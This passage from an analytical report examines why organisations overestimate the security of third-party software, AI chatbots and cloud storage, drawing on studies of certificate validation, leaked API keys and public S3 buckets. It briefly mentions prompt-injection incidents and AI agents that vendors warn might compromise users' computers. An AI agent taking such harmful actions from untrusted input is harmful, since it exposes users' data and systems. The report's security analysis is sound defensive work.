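The ten who chose "only the API" were wrong, because a programmer can misuse a good API, as some of Mousavi's developers did when they switched off certificate validation. The other 30 (75%) accepted that their own work mattered. But the question was about what causes mistakes, so someone could answer "both" and still expect the security team to find them. The participants were also volunteers recruited through GitHub, and they worked with ordinary APIs.

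AI engineers seem more willing to place responsibility elsewhere. Widder and Nafus interviewed one who had built translation demos from existing parts. He said his team didn't take full responsibility for the framework, because it was open source, and that "the final responsibility lies at the client's side". Such remarks struck Widder and Nafus as statements of fact, not excuses. They link these remarks to modularity, the practice of dividing software into parts that people can use without knowing how the other parts work. Modularity also lets a developer connect a chatbot in a week. Their interviews were mainly about ethics, though, and engineers may feel more responsible for a security hole than for a biased translation.

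Even a company that wanted to take responsibility for the whole product might lack the information to do so. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, use the term "accountability horizon" for the point in the supply chain beyond which a company can't see. A company usually knows its direct suppliers and perhaps their suppliers, but often no one further away. A model provider can't foresee every use of its model, and its customers rarely know how the model was trained and tested. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that often nobody knows enough about both sides to assess the risk reliably. Small customers can't easily demand more information, because large providers typically offer take-it-or-leave-it contracts.

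Risk can also come from combining parts, as with the retailer's record and email tools. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that such a risk may not appear until the system is in use.

The horizon explains less than it might seem to, because many integration flaws are on the company's side of it. The retailer can't inspect the provider's servers, but it can see that its own email tool accepts any address. Cloudflare could have listed what Drift's credential allowed it to read. Companies miss these flaws because nobody has the job of looking for them.

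*No One to Blame* (2026) makes the related point that responsibility inside a company can be spread across so many roles and teams that no single person is answerable for the result. These accounts are persuasive, but they rest mostly on interviews and argument. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) notes that researchers have documented relatively little about how the organisations in AI supply chains relate to one another.

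### How many organisations check AI tools before using them?

In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), 64% of organisations said they had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them, up from 37% a year earlier. Reviews were periodic in 40% of organisations, while 24% assessed a tool only once. The remaining third or so had no process.

The average company probably does worse than these figures suggest. The 804 respondents were senior executives, academics and leaders from civil society and the public sector in 92 countries, according to AB magazine's *Companies strengthen cyber defences*. The Forum also wrote the report with Accenture, a consultancy that sells security services. A "yes" shows only that a process exists, which could be a thorough test or a form about data storage, and developers might be able to avoid it.

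The official *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025/26* gives a much lower number. It found that 31% of UK businesses were using, adopting or considering AI, and that only 24% of these had security measures for its risks. A third of the group had no plans to introduce any, according to Alston Privacy, a law firm's blog.

The British survey is meant to represent businesses of all sizes, most of which are very small, so its 24% is probably a better guide to businesses like the lampshade shop than the Forum's 64%. But the survey also includes businesses that were only considering AI and may have had nothing to protect yet, so the share among actual users could be higher.

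A review process also can't cover AI that nobody reports. AI that staff adopt without the organisation's approval is often called "shadow AI". LeadDev's *Shadow AI is leaving software teams dangerously exposed* (2025) describes a survey of 500 security practitioners in four countries, in which 62% said they couldn't see where their organisations used language models. Harness, the company behind the survey, sells software delivery and security tools, so it benefits if the problem looks severe.

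According to the same survey, 34% of developers tell the security team before they start an AI project, 53% before it goes live and 14% only after release or when something goes wrong. The figures add up to 101%, so they seem to be rounded shares of separate answers to one question. If so, about 87% tell security before release, which is less alarming than the article makes it sound. Still, a security team that first hears of a chatbot the day before release can do little before it goes live.

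More than three quarters of enterprises reported a prompt-injection incident. That figure is hard to believe because OWASP has found few recorded cases. Some respondents may have counted failed attempts or harmless tests.

### When does it pay to release an insecure feature?

Besides failing to check for security problems, a team can knowingly release an insecure feature because it gains from the release and other people bear most of the risk.

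Let B be what the team gains by releasing the feature early, L the loss if an attack succeeds, and p the probability that one does. The expected loss is pL. If the team bears only a share s of that loss and considers only its own gains and losses, it releases early when B is greater than spL.

Suppose the team gains $10,000 in bonuses and goodwill by releasing the chatbot on Friday instead of waiting to add a check on the recipient. The early release adds a 5% chance of a leak that would cost the retailer and its customers $1 million, so the expected loss is $50,000. If the team bears a tenth of this, its own expected loss is $5,000, which is less than its gain, so it releases the chatbot. The total expected loss is five times the gain, but the team has not overestimated the chatbot's security, because it estimated the added chance of a leak correctly.

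Underestimating p is a separate error. The team releases the chatbot if it thinks p is below the break-even probability, B/(sL). The table compares a team that knows p is 5% with one that believes it is 0.5%.

| Share of the loss the team bears | Break-even probability | Team that knows p is 5% | Team that thinks p is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | Releases | Releases |
| 50% | 2% | Waits | Releases |
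| 100% | 1% | Waits | Releases |

A team that bears 10% of the loss would release the chatbot even if it knew the true risk. A team that bears the whole loss would wait if it knew the true risk, but it releases the chatbot because it thinks the risk is a tenth of what it is. A company that fixes only the incentives or only the beliefs may therefore still release an insecure chatbot.

An insecure release can be a reasonable decision. If going live on Friday were worth $60,000 to the retailer, the gain would exceed the expected loss, though customers whose addresses leaked might disagree with the decision.

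Incentives can also discourage a team from finding out how risky a component is. Suppose a team bears 10% of the loss, which makes its break-even probability 10%, and is sure that p is lower than that. It has no selfish reason to pay for a security test, because the result would not change its decision. If the team bore the whole loss, its break-even probability would be 1%, and the same test could be well worth the money.

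*Build It, Break It, Fix It* (Parker, Hicks and colleagues, 2019) describes three programming contests, held in 2015 and 2016, that came close to making developers bear the consequences of their own flaws. The 156 teams earned points for programs that worked and ran fast, then lost points when rivals found bugs in them. They lost four times as many points for a security flaw as for an ordinary mistake. Programs in C and C++ scored better at first, but were 11 times more likely to have a reported security bug than programs in languages that rule out many memory errors.

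Most participants had just finished a series of online courses that covered security, but the less successful teams still typically left out encryption, got it wrong or failed to check who was sending a message. Penalties didn't prevent these errors, which suggests that better incentives don't eliminate misjudgement or lack of skill. The contests can't fully rule out deliberate risk-taking, because a team might have chosen C for the early points and accepted the later risk. They also didn't involve AI components.

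### How exceptions become normal

The formula describes what researchers call an amoral calculator, someone who breaks a safety rule when they expect to gain more than they lose. Vaughan's study of the Space Shuttle *Challenger* offers a different explanation, which Barkett and colleagues summarise and apply to AI.

On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, argued against launching the next morning. The forecast was below freezing, and they feared that the rubber O-rings sealing the boosters' joints would fail. NASA launched anyway, and *Challenger* broke apart after 73 seconds, killing all seven astronauts.

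Before the Challenger launch, engineers had seen O-rings erode on earlier flights and had documented it openly. But those flights returned safely, and each return made the erosion seem more acceptable. The launch schedule had already slipped several times, and NASA gradually came to expect anyone who wanted a delay to show that a launch was unsafe, rather than requiring proof that it was safe. In Vaughan's account, the people who approved the launch sincerely believed it was safe. She called this process normalisation of deviance, in which an organisation repeatedly breaks a safety rule without disaster until its staff no longer think of it as breaking a rule.

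Normalisation lowers people's estimate of p in the formula, while the true p stays the same. Suppose the retailer has a rule that a chatbot's token may open only the current customer's record. In March, with a deadline close, the security team allows a token that opens all records "for now", and nothing goes wrong. In May, the developers want to add refunds and ask for the same exception, citing the March decision. By September, a reviewer who objects has to explain why this case is different from the earlier ones.

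A run of releases without a breach is evidence of safety, but very weak evidence. Suppose the team thinks the chance of a visible breach per release is equally likely to be 5% or 0.5%, and ten releases then pass without one. That would happen 60% of the time if the risk were 5% (0.95¹⁰) and 95% of the time if it were 0.5% (0.995¹⁰). By Bayes' rule, the team should now be 61% confident in the lower figure (0.95 divided by 0.95 + 0.60), up from 50%. The evidence is weaker still if the retailer might not notice a breach. Barkett and colleagues are slightly too strong in calling it "a logically invalid inference" to treat the absence of disaster as evidence of safety.

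In Embrace The Red's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger argues that companies increasingly let a model's output trigger important actions without human oversight because "it worked last time". He traces this drift to "temporary" shortcuts that teams stop questioning because the systems keep working. His examples include vendors that promote AI agents while warning customers that the agents might compromise their computers.

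This account of how a company could come to overestimate an AI component's security is plausible but hasn't yet been tested. Rehberger doesn't follow any company's decisions over time. Barkett and colleagues write about the laboratories that develop the most advanced AI models, not the companies that build those models into products. They also chose famous disasters as their cases, and acknowledge that these show how the process works but not how often it ends in failure. Many organisations may have taken similar shortcuts without coming to harm.

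NASA's engineers also had eroded O-rings to look at, whereas the retailer may get no warning signs. If nobody ever recognised the broad token as a risk, the problem is ignorance rather than normalised deviance. On the other hand, an attacker, unlike cold weather, might search for the weakest point, so a component's past record could be a worse guide to its future than a shuttle's was.

### Misjudgement or accepted risk?

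Rehberger says that designers are either unaware that a model's output can't be trusted or "simply accepting the deviance". He doesn't say which is more common, and the surveys can't show this either.

Many organisations know that AI carries security risks. In the World Economic Forum survey, 87% named AI-related vulnerabilities as the fastest-growing cyber risk of 2025, yet about a third of organisations had no process for assessing AI tools. In the Harness survey, 63% of the security practitioners thought AI applications were more vulnerable than traditional software. To knowingly accept the risk of releasing a particular chatbot, an organisation needs an estimate of p for that chatbot, which a general worry about AI doesn't provide. In Park's experiment, the students who distrusted AI code still handed in insecure code.

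The evidence for misjudgement is more direct but narrower. Most developers in Mousavi's study thought their insecure encryption code was secure. They rated the code after finishing it, so a wish to release it early can't easily explain the error. Still, correct beliefs might not have changed what they delivered.

A better test would be to tell teams the true risk and see whether they change their plans. If a team then delayed the release, its original plan had depended on misjudging the risk. If it went ahead unchanged, its incentives were probably enough to explain the decision. Without such evidence, nobody can say what share of insecure releases comes from misjudged risk and what share from incentives.

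The two categories also fit a single person better than a company. The retailer's developer may believe the email tool is safe while a security engineer has doubts about chatbots in general, and the manager who approves the release may have heard from neither. A manager who was never told about the risk hasn't meaningfully accepted it. Even the team that correctly put p at 5% accepted only its own tenth of the loss. The retailer and its customers would bear the rest, and the customers were probably never asked to accept it.

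## What happened when developers adopted encryption and web APIs, and what helped?

Developers built other companies' software into their products long before they could add AI. Two of their security mistakes, failing to check certificates and leaking keys, are old enough to show what the remedies achieved.

Mousavi's participants got certificate validation wrong. This step checks who issued a server's certificate, which rules out home-made ones, and whether the certificate names the right server. Web browsers do both checks for their users, but in other programs, such as the software that sends card details from an online shop to a payment company, developers have to make sure the checks happen.

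### Payment software that trusted impostors

Georgiev, Iyengar and colleagues (2012), in *The Most Dangerous Code in the World*, set up a laptop as an impostor server and redirected programs' connections to it. The laptop presented each program with three certificates: a home-made one with the right name, a home-made one with a wrong name, and a genuine one for an unrelated website. If a program connected anyway, the researchers studied its code to find out why.

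Many important programs connected, including Amazon's and PayPal's payment kits, which online shops used to send customers' payment details, and the payment modules of four popular shopping-cart packages. Chase's Android banking app also failed, so anyone who controlled a customer's Wi-Fi could have collected their login. The study shows that serious software had this flaw, but the researchers give no overall failure rate.

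The encryption libraries mostly worked correctly. The mistakes were in the code that used them, and ordinary testing couldn't reveal those mistakes because a program that accepts every certificate also accepts the right one. Georgiev and colleagues thought it was obvious that many of these programs had never been tested with any certificate except the intended server's.

### An option that looked like true or false

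Amazon's mistake involved libcurl, a library that many programs use to exchange data with servers. Its VERIFYPEER option controls whether libcurl checks who issued a server's certificate, and takes true or false. A similarly named option, VERIFYHOST, controls how libcurl checks the name on the certificate, but in 2012 it took a number.

| Value of VERIFYHOST | What libcurl did in 2012 |
|---|---|
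| 0 | Accepted a certificate with any name or none |
| 1 | Checked that the certificate contained a name, but not whose |
| 2 (the default) | Checked that the name matched the server |

Amazon's developers set both options to "true". For the name check, "true" counted as 1, so the line meant to turn the check on turned it off. If they had left the line out, the default would have protected them.

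PayPal made the same mistake while correcting another. An earlier version of one of its kits set both options to "false", which turned off all validation. In April 2012 PayPal released a version that set both to "true". This stopped attackers with home-made certificates but not those with a genuine certificate for another site. Its developer presumably believed the new version made the connection secure, so that version is better evidence of overestimated security than the original code. It is also a good example of an API blindspot outside the laboratory.

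### Was libcurl to blame?

Georgiev and colleagues called this part of libcurl "almost perversely bad". Daniel Stenberg, libcurl's lead developer, disagrees in *disabling cert checks* (2025). He points out that libcurl has validated certificates by default since 2002, and says its design is not why so many programs fail to validate them.

He changed the option anyway. According to curl's documentation, version 7.28.1 rejected the value 1 with an error and kept the existing setting. Since version 7.66.0, 1 has meant the same as 2. A program with Amazon's mistake should therefore have started checking names once it ran with the new libcurl, even if nobody edited its code.

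But this change didn't stop developers from turning validation off on purpose. In February 2025 Stenberg searched GitHub for code that set VERIFYPEER to "FALSE" or 0 and got about 293,000 matches. Some are harmless, for example because the code runs only in tests, but a quick look found many that were not. VERIFYPEER has always been a true-or-false option, so these developers can't have made Amazon's mistake. Georgiev and colleagues were right that a confusing option caused some serious flaws, but Stenberg seems right that it doesn't explain most of the unvalidated connections that remain.

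Developers often turn off validation to get rid of an error. For instance, the name check fails if a test server uses a certificate made for the live site. Georgiev and colleagues quote a developer on a forum who wanted to accept any certificate "because I'm only ever pointing to one server". This reasoning is mistaken because an attacker can redirect the connection. Other developers accept the risk knowingly and don't overestimate their product's security. A reader of Stenberg's post described a device that had no way to store a list of trusted authorities. The reader's team turned off both checks, knowing this was bad, because customers needed the device to connect.

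A fix can also fail to reach the programs that need it. Version 3 of Apache HttpClient, a Java library, did not check names. Version 4 did, but it was a major redesign, so switching took work. Years later, Georgiev and colleagues found that other widely used packages still included version 3. Amazon's library for controlling rented cloud machines relied on one of those packages and inherited the flaw. Stenberg avoided this problem by keeping libcurl compatible with old programs.

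### Google's new defaults for Android

In 2012, Fahl and colleagues examined 13,500 popular free Android apps and found that 8% were open to attack because of unsafe certificate validation. Android validated certificates correctly, but developers could replace its checks with their own code. *Why Eve and Mallory Still Love Android* (Oltrogge, Huaman and colleagues, 2021) reports that 95% of the apps that did this had code that turned validation off.

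Google tried to make custom validation code unnecessary. Android 7, released in August 2016, introduced the Network Security Configuration, a short settings file. A developer whose test server has an unusual certificate can list it there, in a section that has no effect in the published app. This keeps developers from making the common mistake of turning off validation for testing and forgetting to turn it back on. In August 2018, Android 9 began to block unencrypted connections unless the developer allowed them. However, Google still let developers write custom validation code, which in some cases overrides the settings file.

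To see how developers used the file, Oltrogge and colleagues collected 1,335,322 free apps that had received an update since Android 7. Of the 99,212 with custom settings, 88.87% weakened Android's defaults. This percentage covers only apps whose developers changed the settings, and developers who were happy with the defaults had little reason to do so. The apps with weakened settings made up 6.6% of the whole collection.

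The 6.6% is too low, though, because developers could also allow unencrypted connections in an older settings file. Among the 565,910 apps built for Android 9 or later, 84,060 did so in the new file and 174,369 in the old one. Some apps may appear in both counts, so at most 46% allowed unencrypted connections and at least 54% kept the default. The default probably protected many apps whose developers never thought about it, but developers often overrode it.

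An app that allows unencrypted connections may not send anything sensitive over them. The researchers therefore installed 20 randomly chosen apps that allowed such connections and watched their traffic. Thirteen sent user data unencrypted. Most of this was advertising and tracking data, but a smart-home app and a school app sent usernames and passwords. Of another 20 apps chosen because they probably handled sensitive data, 11 sent login details unencrypted.

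Some developers weakened the settings because a supplier told them to. The instructions for MoPub, an advertising library, included a sample file that allowed unencrypted connections to every site except "example.com", a placeholder. Oltrogge and colleagues found the sample, unchanged, in 1,609 apps. Other developers weakened the settings unnecessarily, as in 8,935 apps that allowed unencrypted connections to particular sites even though those sites also offered encrypted ones.

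### What the app store let through

Google also announced that its app store, Google Play, would block apps with unsafe validation code. The rules took effect between May 2016 and March 2017. To test them, Oltrogge and colleagues submitted 18 apps with unsafe code, and Google Play blocked only two.

The store accepted apps that didn't validate certificates at all, including one that used the most common 2012 name for code that skips this check. It blocked an app that ignored every certificate error when displaying web pages, but accepted the same code behind a debugging switch. The other app it blocked contained an outdated crash-reporting library whose unsafe code never ran. These 18 apps were variations on a few known mistakes, so they don't measure what share of all unsafe apps the store catches, but Google had said it would stop exactly these mistakes.

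An automatic analysis of 15,000 randomly chosen apps then found unsafe validation code in 5,511 (37%). The tool couldn't tell whether an app ever ran the code, so the share open to attack was probably lower. In a 2014 study that Oltrogge and colleagues cite, Sounthiraraj and colleagues flagged 1,453 apps and confirmed the flaw in 726, about half. If half of the 5,511 apps were also vulnerable, that would be about 18% of the sample, but this is a rough guess because the two studies used different tools.

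Oltrogge and colleagues say their result is in line with the findings from 2012, yet 37% is more than four times Fahl's 8%. The studies used different tools, which may explain the gap, so the figures don't show whether the problem grew or shrank. But unsafe code was still common several years after the store began its checks. Developers whose apps passed the review might also have taken that as a sign that the apps were secure, although nobody asked them.

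### A warning inside the library

Warnings in documentation are easy to miss or ignore. Python's documentation had a warning in a bright pink box that its standard web modules did not validate certificates, but Georgiev and colleagues found that a Mozilla project still used one of them to connect to PayPal.

In *Developers Deserve Security Warnings, Too*, Gorski, Lo Iacono and colleagues (2018) tested a warning that appears when a developer runs insecure code. They changed PyCrypto, an encryption library for Python, to display a message whenever a program used certain weak methods. The message identified the line of code, explained the risk, offered secure replacement code and included instructions for turning the warning off.

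The researchers invited developers to an online study without mentioning security. They randomly assigned each participant to the changed library or the original, and asked them to encrypt some text and create and store an encryption key. The instructions said that the app's users might work in dangerous places and have their devices hacked, so participants had some reason to think about security. The results cover 53 people, who had programmed for 16 years on average.

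Developers who saw a warning made their code secure in 8 of 11 cases (73%). Developers with the original library wrote code that would have triggered the warning in 22 cases, and made it secure in one of them (5%). The odds ratio is 56 (8/3 against 1/21).

The effect was clearly large, but its exact size is uncertain. With only 11 cases, the true success rate could plausibly be from about 40% to 94%. Five other people dropped out after seeing a warning. If all five had left their code insecure, the rate would fall to about 50%, which is still far better than 5%.

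Only 11 of the 22 insecure cases among developers with the changed library triggered a warning, because the researchers had covered only certain methods. A developer who sees no warning could also assume that the code is safe. Overall, 51% of solutions were secure with the changed library, compared with 27% with the original.

Unusually, participants in this study also judged whether their own solutions were secure. On the text task, everyone who saw a warning judged correctly, compared with 66% of developers who made similar mistakes with the original library. But only seven people saw a warning on that task, and the result was reversed on the key task, where 73% judged correctly with the changed library and everyone did with the original. There is no consistent evidence that the warning improved developers' judgement, although it clearly improved their code.

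Better-designed warnings might help more. *Listen to Developers* (2020) points out that earlier warnings drew on research about ordinary computer users and on the opinions of security experts, without considering what developers themselves thought.

### API keys in public code

Developers using web APIs could also make a security mistake that didn't stop their programs from working. The easiest place to put an API key is in the code, but if the developer uploads that code to a public GitHub repository, anyone can copy the key.

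Meli, McNiece and Reaves (2019), in *How Bad Can It Git*, searched nearly six months of new GitHub uploads, starting in October 2017, along with a snapshot of older code. They looked for keys with a recognisable format, such as Amazon's, which begin with "AKIA". They found 201,642 different secrets in more than 100,000 repositories. About three quarters were credentials for web APIs, and the rest were private encryption keys. From a sample they checked by hand, they estimated that 89% of the secrets were sensitive, rather than, for example, dummy keys for tests.

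Inexperience doesn't seem to explain the leaks. Developers who leaked secrets were about as active on GitHub as developers in a random sample of repositories. One developer who exposed the Amazon credentials of a European government agency claimed nearly ten years of experience.

After 16 days, 81% of the secrets were still there. Meli and colleagues think these developers probably didn't know about the leak or underestimated the risk. But some may have cancelled the key without deleting it, which would have been a sound response. The researchers never tried to use the keys, so they couldn't tell which ones still worked.

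Deleting a key without cancelling it gives little protection, and developers who believe it solves the problem are overestimating their security. New files appeared in GitHub's search after a median of 20 seconds, so a thief could find a key almost immediately. GitHub also keeps earlier versions of a file, and none of the developers who deleted a secret had removed it from that history.

### Can scanners stop the leaks?

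A scanner that runs before an upload can prevent a leak, but only if it recognises the key. Meli and colleagues tested TruffleHog, a popular scanner, on the secrets from their live search, and it detected only 25% of them. Suppose 10% of projects contain a secret and TruffleHog never raises false alarms. If it finds nothing in a particular project, the chance that the project contains a secret falls only from 10% to 7.7% (0.075 / (0.075 + 0.90)), so a developer who treats the clean result as proof that there are no secrets overestimates the project's security.

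GitHub was then testing a different approach, token scanning, which looked for keys in public code and reported them to the companies that had issued them, so that those companies could cancel them. This can work even if the developer never notices the leak. But scanning finds a key only after it is public, so a thief may find it first, and it depends on the issuer taking part.

Both kinds of scanner also work best on keys with a distinctive format. Meli and colleagues considered about 50 well-known services and found such formats at only 11 companies. Passwords are even harder to find because they can look like any other text. An issuer can help by starting its keys with a recognisable prefix, as Amazon does, without making them easier to guess.

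The study came too early to show how well GitHub's scanning worked, and its data predate commercial keys for large language models. Leaks did not stop. *Pushed by Accident* (2023) surveyed 109 developers and found that 30.3% had encountered leaked secrets. It asked about past experience in general, so it can't show whether leaks had become rarer. Neither study measures how many leaks automatic blocking prevents.

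### Safer products, uncorrected beliefs

Most of these remedies can make a product safer without correcting the developer's beliefs. When libcurl began to treat a setting of 1 like 2, developers who had made Amazon's mistake could go on believing that their name check had always worked. Android's defaults protect apps whose developers have never heard of certificate validation. Once a company cancels a leaked key, a thief can't use it, but the developer may never learn of the leak and may later upload another key.

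Such remedies don't depend on why the developer was wrong, so they should also help developers in a hurry, although none of these studies measured haste. They work less well when a secure setting causes an error the developer wants to remove. One line of code still turns off validation in libcurl, and one setting still allows unencrypted connections on Android.

Georgiev and colleagues suggested that libraries should explain what such a choice means. For example, a library could replace the option to verify the hostname with the question "Anyone can impersonate the server. Ok or not?" A developer who answered "ok" would be accepting a risk, not overestimating security. The researchers did not test whether this wording would lead fewer developers to turn the check off.

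## What happened when companies moved to cloud services, and what helped?

A company that moves to the cloud rents storage and computers from a provider instead of running its own. As with an AI component, a developer can start using them quickly but still has to decide who gets access.

### Who is responsible for what?

Amazon Web Services (AWS) splits security duties with its customers under a *shared responsibility model*. AWS handles security "of" the cloud, and the customer handles security "in" the cloud. The division depends on the service. A company that rents a virtual machine has to update the operating system and set up the firewall itself. For S3, its file storage service, AWS runs the machines, operating system and storage software, while the customer manages the data and sets the permissions.

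Suppose the retailer keeps its chatbot's transcripts in S3. AWS has to keep intruders out of its data centres and fix bugs in the storage software. But if the retailer's developer makes the transcripts public, anyone can download them even when S3 is working correctly.

A customer misreads the shared responsibility model by assuming that the provider of a well-defended service also manages the permissions. Educative's *What is the AWS shared responsibility model?*, which is teaching material, reverses the division by assigning security "within the cloud" to AWS and security "of the cloud" to the customer. It then lists several of the customer's duties correctly, so this may be a slip, but a reader who remembered only the first part could leave the permissions to Amazon. Nobody appears to have measured how many customers have this misunderstanding.

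Customers also decide what their other suppliers can access. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2024) found that in 10% of cases where AWS customers had given an outside supplier access, the supplier could read all the data in the customer's account or take over the account. Datadog, which sells cloud monitoring and security software, points out that a supplier that only monitors machines doesn't need to read stored files. Cloudflare's chatbot supplier, Drift, had similarly broad access.

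### How private storage became public

S3 keeps files in "buckets". Each bucket has a unique name that forms part of a web address, so anyone who knows or guesses the name can request the files. The permissions determine whether the request succeeds.

Jeff Barr writes in AWS's *Heads-Up*, a post about changes to S3, that buckets have always been private by default. If strangers can read a bucket, someone must have changed its permissions or used a script that did. So insecure defaults can't explain these exposures, just as they can't explain why Android developers switched off secure settings.

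Some customers make an S3 bucket public on purpose, for example to publish the images on a website. Others may do it to get rid of an error. Datadog's *State of AWS Security* (2022) suggests that teams loosen permissions after seeing "access denied" too many times. It found that only 2% of buckets were public, but 36% of the organisations using S3 had at least one public bucket.

### Two million buckets

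No public list of buckets exists, so researchers have to find bucket names themselves. For *Stratosphere*, Cable, Gregory and colleagues (2021) collected names from search results, public code and records of internet address lookups, then adapted password-cracking methods to guess more. They found 2.1 million buckets this way at Amazon, Google and the Chinese company Alibaba.

Anyone could list the files in about 173,000 of the cloud storage buckets studied. Judging by file names, 10.6% of these public buckets held sensitive data, such as database copies or private encryption keys. One bucket exposed more than 8,000 documents from a travel agency, including passports.

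The problem seemed to be getting worse at AWS. Cable and colleagues looked at how often strangers could add files to a public bucket, delete files or change the permissions. AWS buckets created or last updated within the past year were on average four times as likely to have such a flaw as those from ten years earlier, and 1.6 times as likely as those from five years earlier. They found no such trend at Google.

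This doesn't necessarily mean that customers had become more careless, because owners of older buckets had had more time to find and fix mistakes or delete the bucket. Strangers can also update a bucket that anyone can write to, which would make an old, badly configured bucket look recent. They had left files in 4,769 of the public buckets. The researchers could check permissions only where the owner had left them readable, as with about a quarter of AWS's public buckets.

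Cable and colleagues think AWS's poor results are very likely due to its complicated permissions. AWS offered more than 100 separate permissions, compared with 14 at Google and three simple settings at Alibaba. But simplicity wasn't enough. Among public buckets with readable permissions, strangers could write to 57% at Alibaba, 13% at AWS and 6% at Google. The Alibaba figure comes from only 123 buckets, so it may be unrepresentative.

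Complexity better explains a mistake that appeared only at AWS. The researchers found 636 buckets where strangers couldn't list the files but could change the permissions. An owner who tried to list the files from outside would fail and might conclude that the bucket was private, but an attacker could grant themselves access and then list them.

Some owners may also have relied on obscure names to protect their buckets. Public buckets with sensitive files or dangerous permissions were twice as likely as other public buckets to have hard-to-guess names. An owner who treated the name like a password would have overestimated the bucket's security, since Cable's programs could guess many such names. However, software often generates long random names, so the pattern may not reflect what owners believed.

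### Would anyone tell the owner?

Many of the files that strangers left in these buckets were warnings that the bucket was open. Cable and colleagues found 7,475 of these warnings. In 46% of cases, the owner apparently didn't notice and went on uploading files, sometimes for years. This is weak evidence of a mistaken belief, because a program may have been uploading the files while nobody thought about the bucket.

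The provider is better placed to warn owners because it has their email addresses. In *Using Honeybuckets to Characterize Cloud Storage Scanning in the Wild*, Izhikevich, Savage and colleagues (2023) set up 232 decoy buckets on S3 over a total of eight months to see what happens to exposed buckets. They named most of them after real organisations and filled them with fake data. A stranger listed the files in one bucket, called "walmartdownload", within 40 minutes.

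In the second part of the study, 120 buckets each contained a document with login details for a server that the researchers controlled. Visitors from 182 internet addresses downloaded it. Eight of them tried to log in, and three of those tried all 1,000 possible versions of the password. Only one visitor emailed to report that the bucket was open, and then repeatedly asked for a reward.

AWS warned the researchers about only four of the 232 buckets. The researchers looked into two of AWS's reports and found that both came from complaints by people who had found the buckets while searching for particular companies' names, not from automatic detection. The researchers had encrypted the fake financial files in the 120 buckets to avoid setting off alarms, so AWS might do better with ordinary customer data. AWS also can't easily tell whether a bucket was made public by mistake, though it could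 ask the owner.

Still, a customer who gets no warning from AWS should be only slightly reassured. If AWS warns the owners of 4 in 232 exposed buckets, an owner who thought a bucket had, say, a 10% chance of being exposed should lower that estimate only to 9.8% after getting no warning.

### A second lock

In 2018 AWS introduced Block Public Access, a setting that prevents one mistaken permission from making a private S3 bucket public. When the setting is on, S3 rejects a policy that would grant public access and returns an error. A customer who wants to publish a bucket has to remove the block before granting access. The customer can also apply the block to a whole account, including existing buckets.

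At first, customers had to turn the block on themselves. By December 2022, AWS was turning it on for new buckets created on its website, but not for those created by code. Between 5 and 28 April 2023, AWS extended it to every new bucket (AWS, 2023).

The years in between matter because companies often create buckets with scripts and templates. For more than four years, a template that made buckets public would do so each time a developer reused it, unless someone had turned on the block. Cable's data also suggest that offering the block was not enough. The share of AWS's public buckets with dangerous permissions dipped in 2017 and 2018, when AWS launched a tool for finding exposed data and published security advice. It then began to rise again and was higher still in 2020, even though the block was available. Many other things changed in those years, including how easy it was for beginners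 to use the cloud, so the block may have prevented an even larger rise.

The 2023 change also left existing buckets as they were, and some could date back to S3's launch in 2006. AWS's security recommendation *ACCT.08* warns that customers can still expose older buckets by mistake. It advises them to turn on the block, but this can't help owners who have forgotten that a bucket exists.

### Did exposure fall?

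Datadog's yearly reports provide the best measurements. They use data from the accounts of its own customers, more than 600 organisations in 2022 and thousands since. The 2023 figures come from Datadog's 2023 *State of Cloud Security*, and the 2025 Azure figure comes from Datadog Security Labs (2025). Containers in Azure, Microsoft's cloud, are the equivalent of buckets.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
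|---|---|---|---|---|
| S3 buckets covered by the block | 52% | 72% | 79% | no figure |
| S3 buckets open to the public | 2% | 1.5% | 1.48% | no figure |
| Azure containers open to the public | no figure | 5% | 2.6% | 1.3% |

The share of buckets with the block rose from 52% to 72% in the year of the new default, but the default can't easily explain the whole increase. If every new bucket had the block and nobody changed or deleted an old one, the number of buckets would have had to grow by 71% that year. Many customers probably also turned on the block for existing buckets. Datadog credits wider awareness as well as the default. Coverage then began to level off, according to *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2025).

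The share of public buckets was 1.5% a few months after the new default and 1.48% a year later, although the block covered more buckets by then. Perhaps most of the newly protected buckets would have stayed private anyway, and many of the public ones were public on purpose. Datadog reported a higher share, 2%, in 2022, but it used a broader definition of "public" that year, so there is no reliable comparison of public S3 buckets before and after April 2023.

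Cybersecurity Dive reports that the security company Tenable scanned public cloud storage between October 2024 and March 2025 and found sensitive data in nearly one bucket in ten. Cable found about the same share several years earlier, though by a different method.

The Azure figures are more promising. Microsoft began blocking public access by default for storage accounts created after November 2023, just after Datadog had collected that year's data. By September 2024 the share of storage accounts that were public had roughly halved, and it halved again the following year. Datadog takes this as a sign that secure defaults are powerful.

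That may be right, but the percentages could have fallen without anyone closing an exposed container. If the number of containers had nearly doubled and all the new ones were private, the public share would have dropped from 5% to 2.6%. The default would then have protected the new containers without making customers with exposed old ones any safer.

It is also unclear what share of Azure containers had the block before the change. Datadog's 2023 report gives the share as both "two out of five" and 21% in the same sentence. The share was 42% in 2024, so it either doubled or hardly changed. If it hardly changed, the new default is a less convincing explanation for the fall in public containers.

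No published study seems to isolate the effect of either default. Datadog's customers differ from year to year, and publicity about leaks changed at the same time as the defaults. AWS's change would allow a better test, because it reached different regions on different days in April 2023. For each region, researchers could take buckets that scripts created just before and just after the change, and compare how many were public a year later.

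### Services that started out open

With some other products, a developer could expose data by keeping the default settings. Early versions of MongoDB, a popular database, accepted connections from other machines and required no password unless the operator had set up logins. If the machine was on the internet with no firewall, anyone who found it could read the data. Since version 3.6, released in 2017, MongoDB has by default accepted connections only from the machine it runs on.

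In 2023, MongoDB was still among the databases that Datadog most often found exposed to the internet on rented machines. This doesn't show that the new default failed, because a popular database will appear often in any such count, and an exposed one may still require a password. There is also no earlier figure to compare it with.

Differences between providers are another hint that defaults matter. Google's default network settings allowed remote logins from anywhere, and 13% of its customers' virtual machines were reachable from the internet, compared with 7% at AWS and 3% at Azure. Datadog suspects the open default is the reason, though the three providers also have different customers, who may have different needs.

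### The metadata service and Capital One

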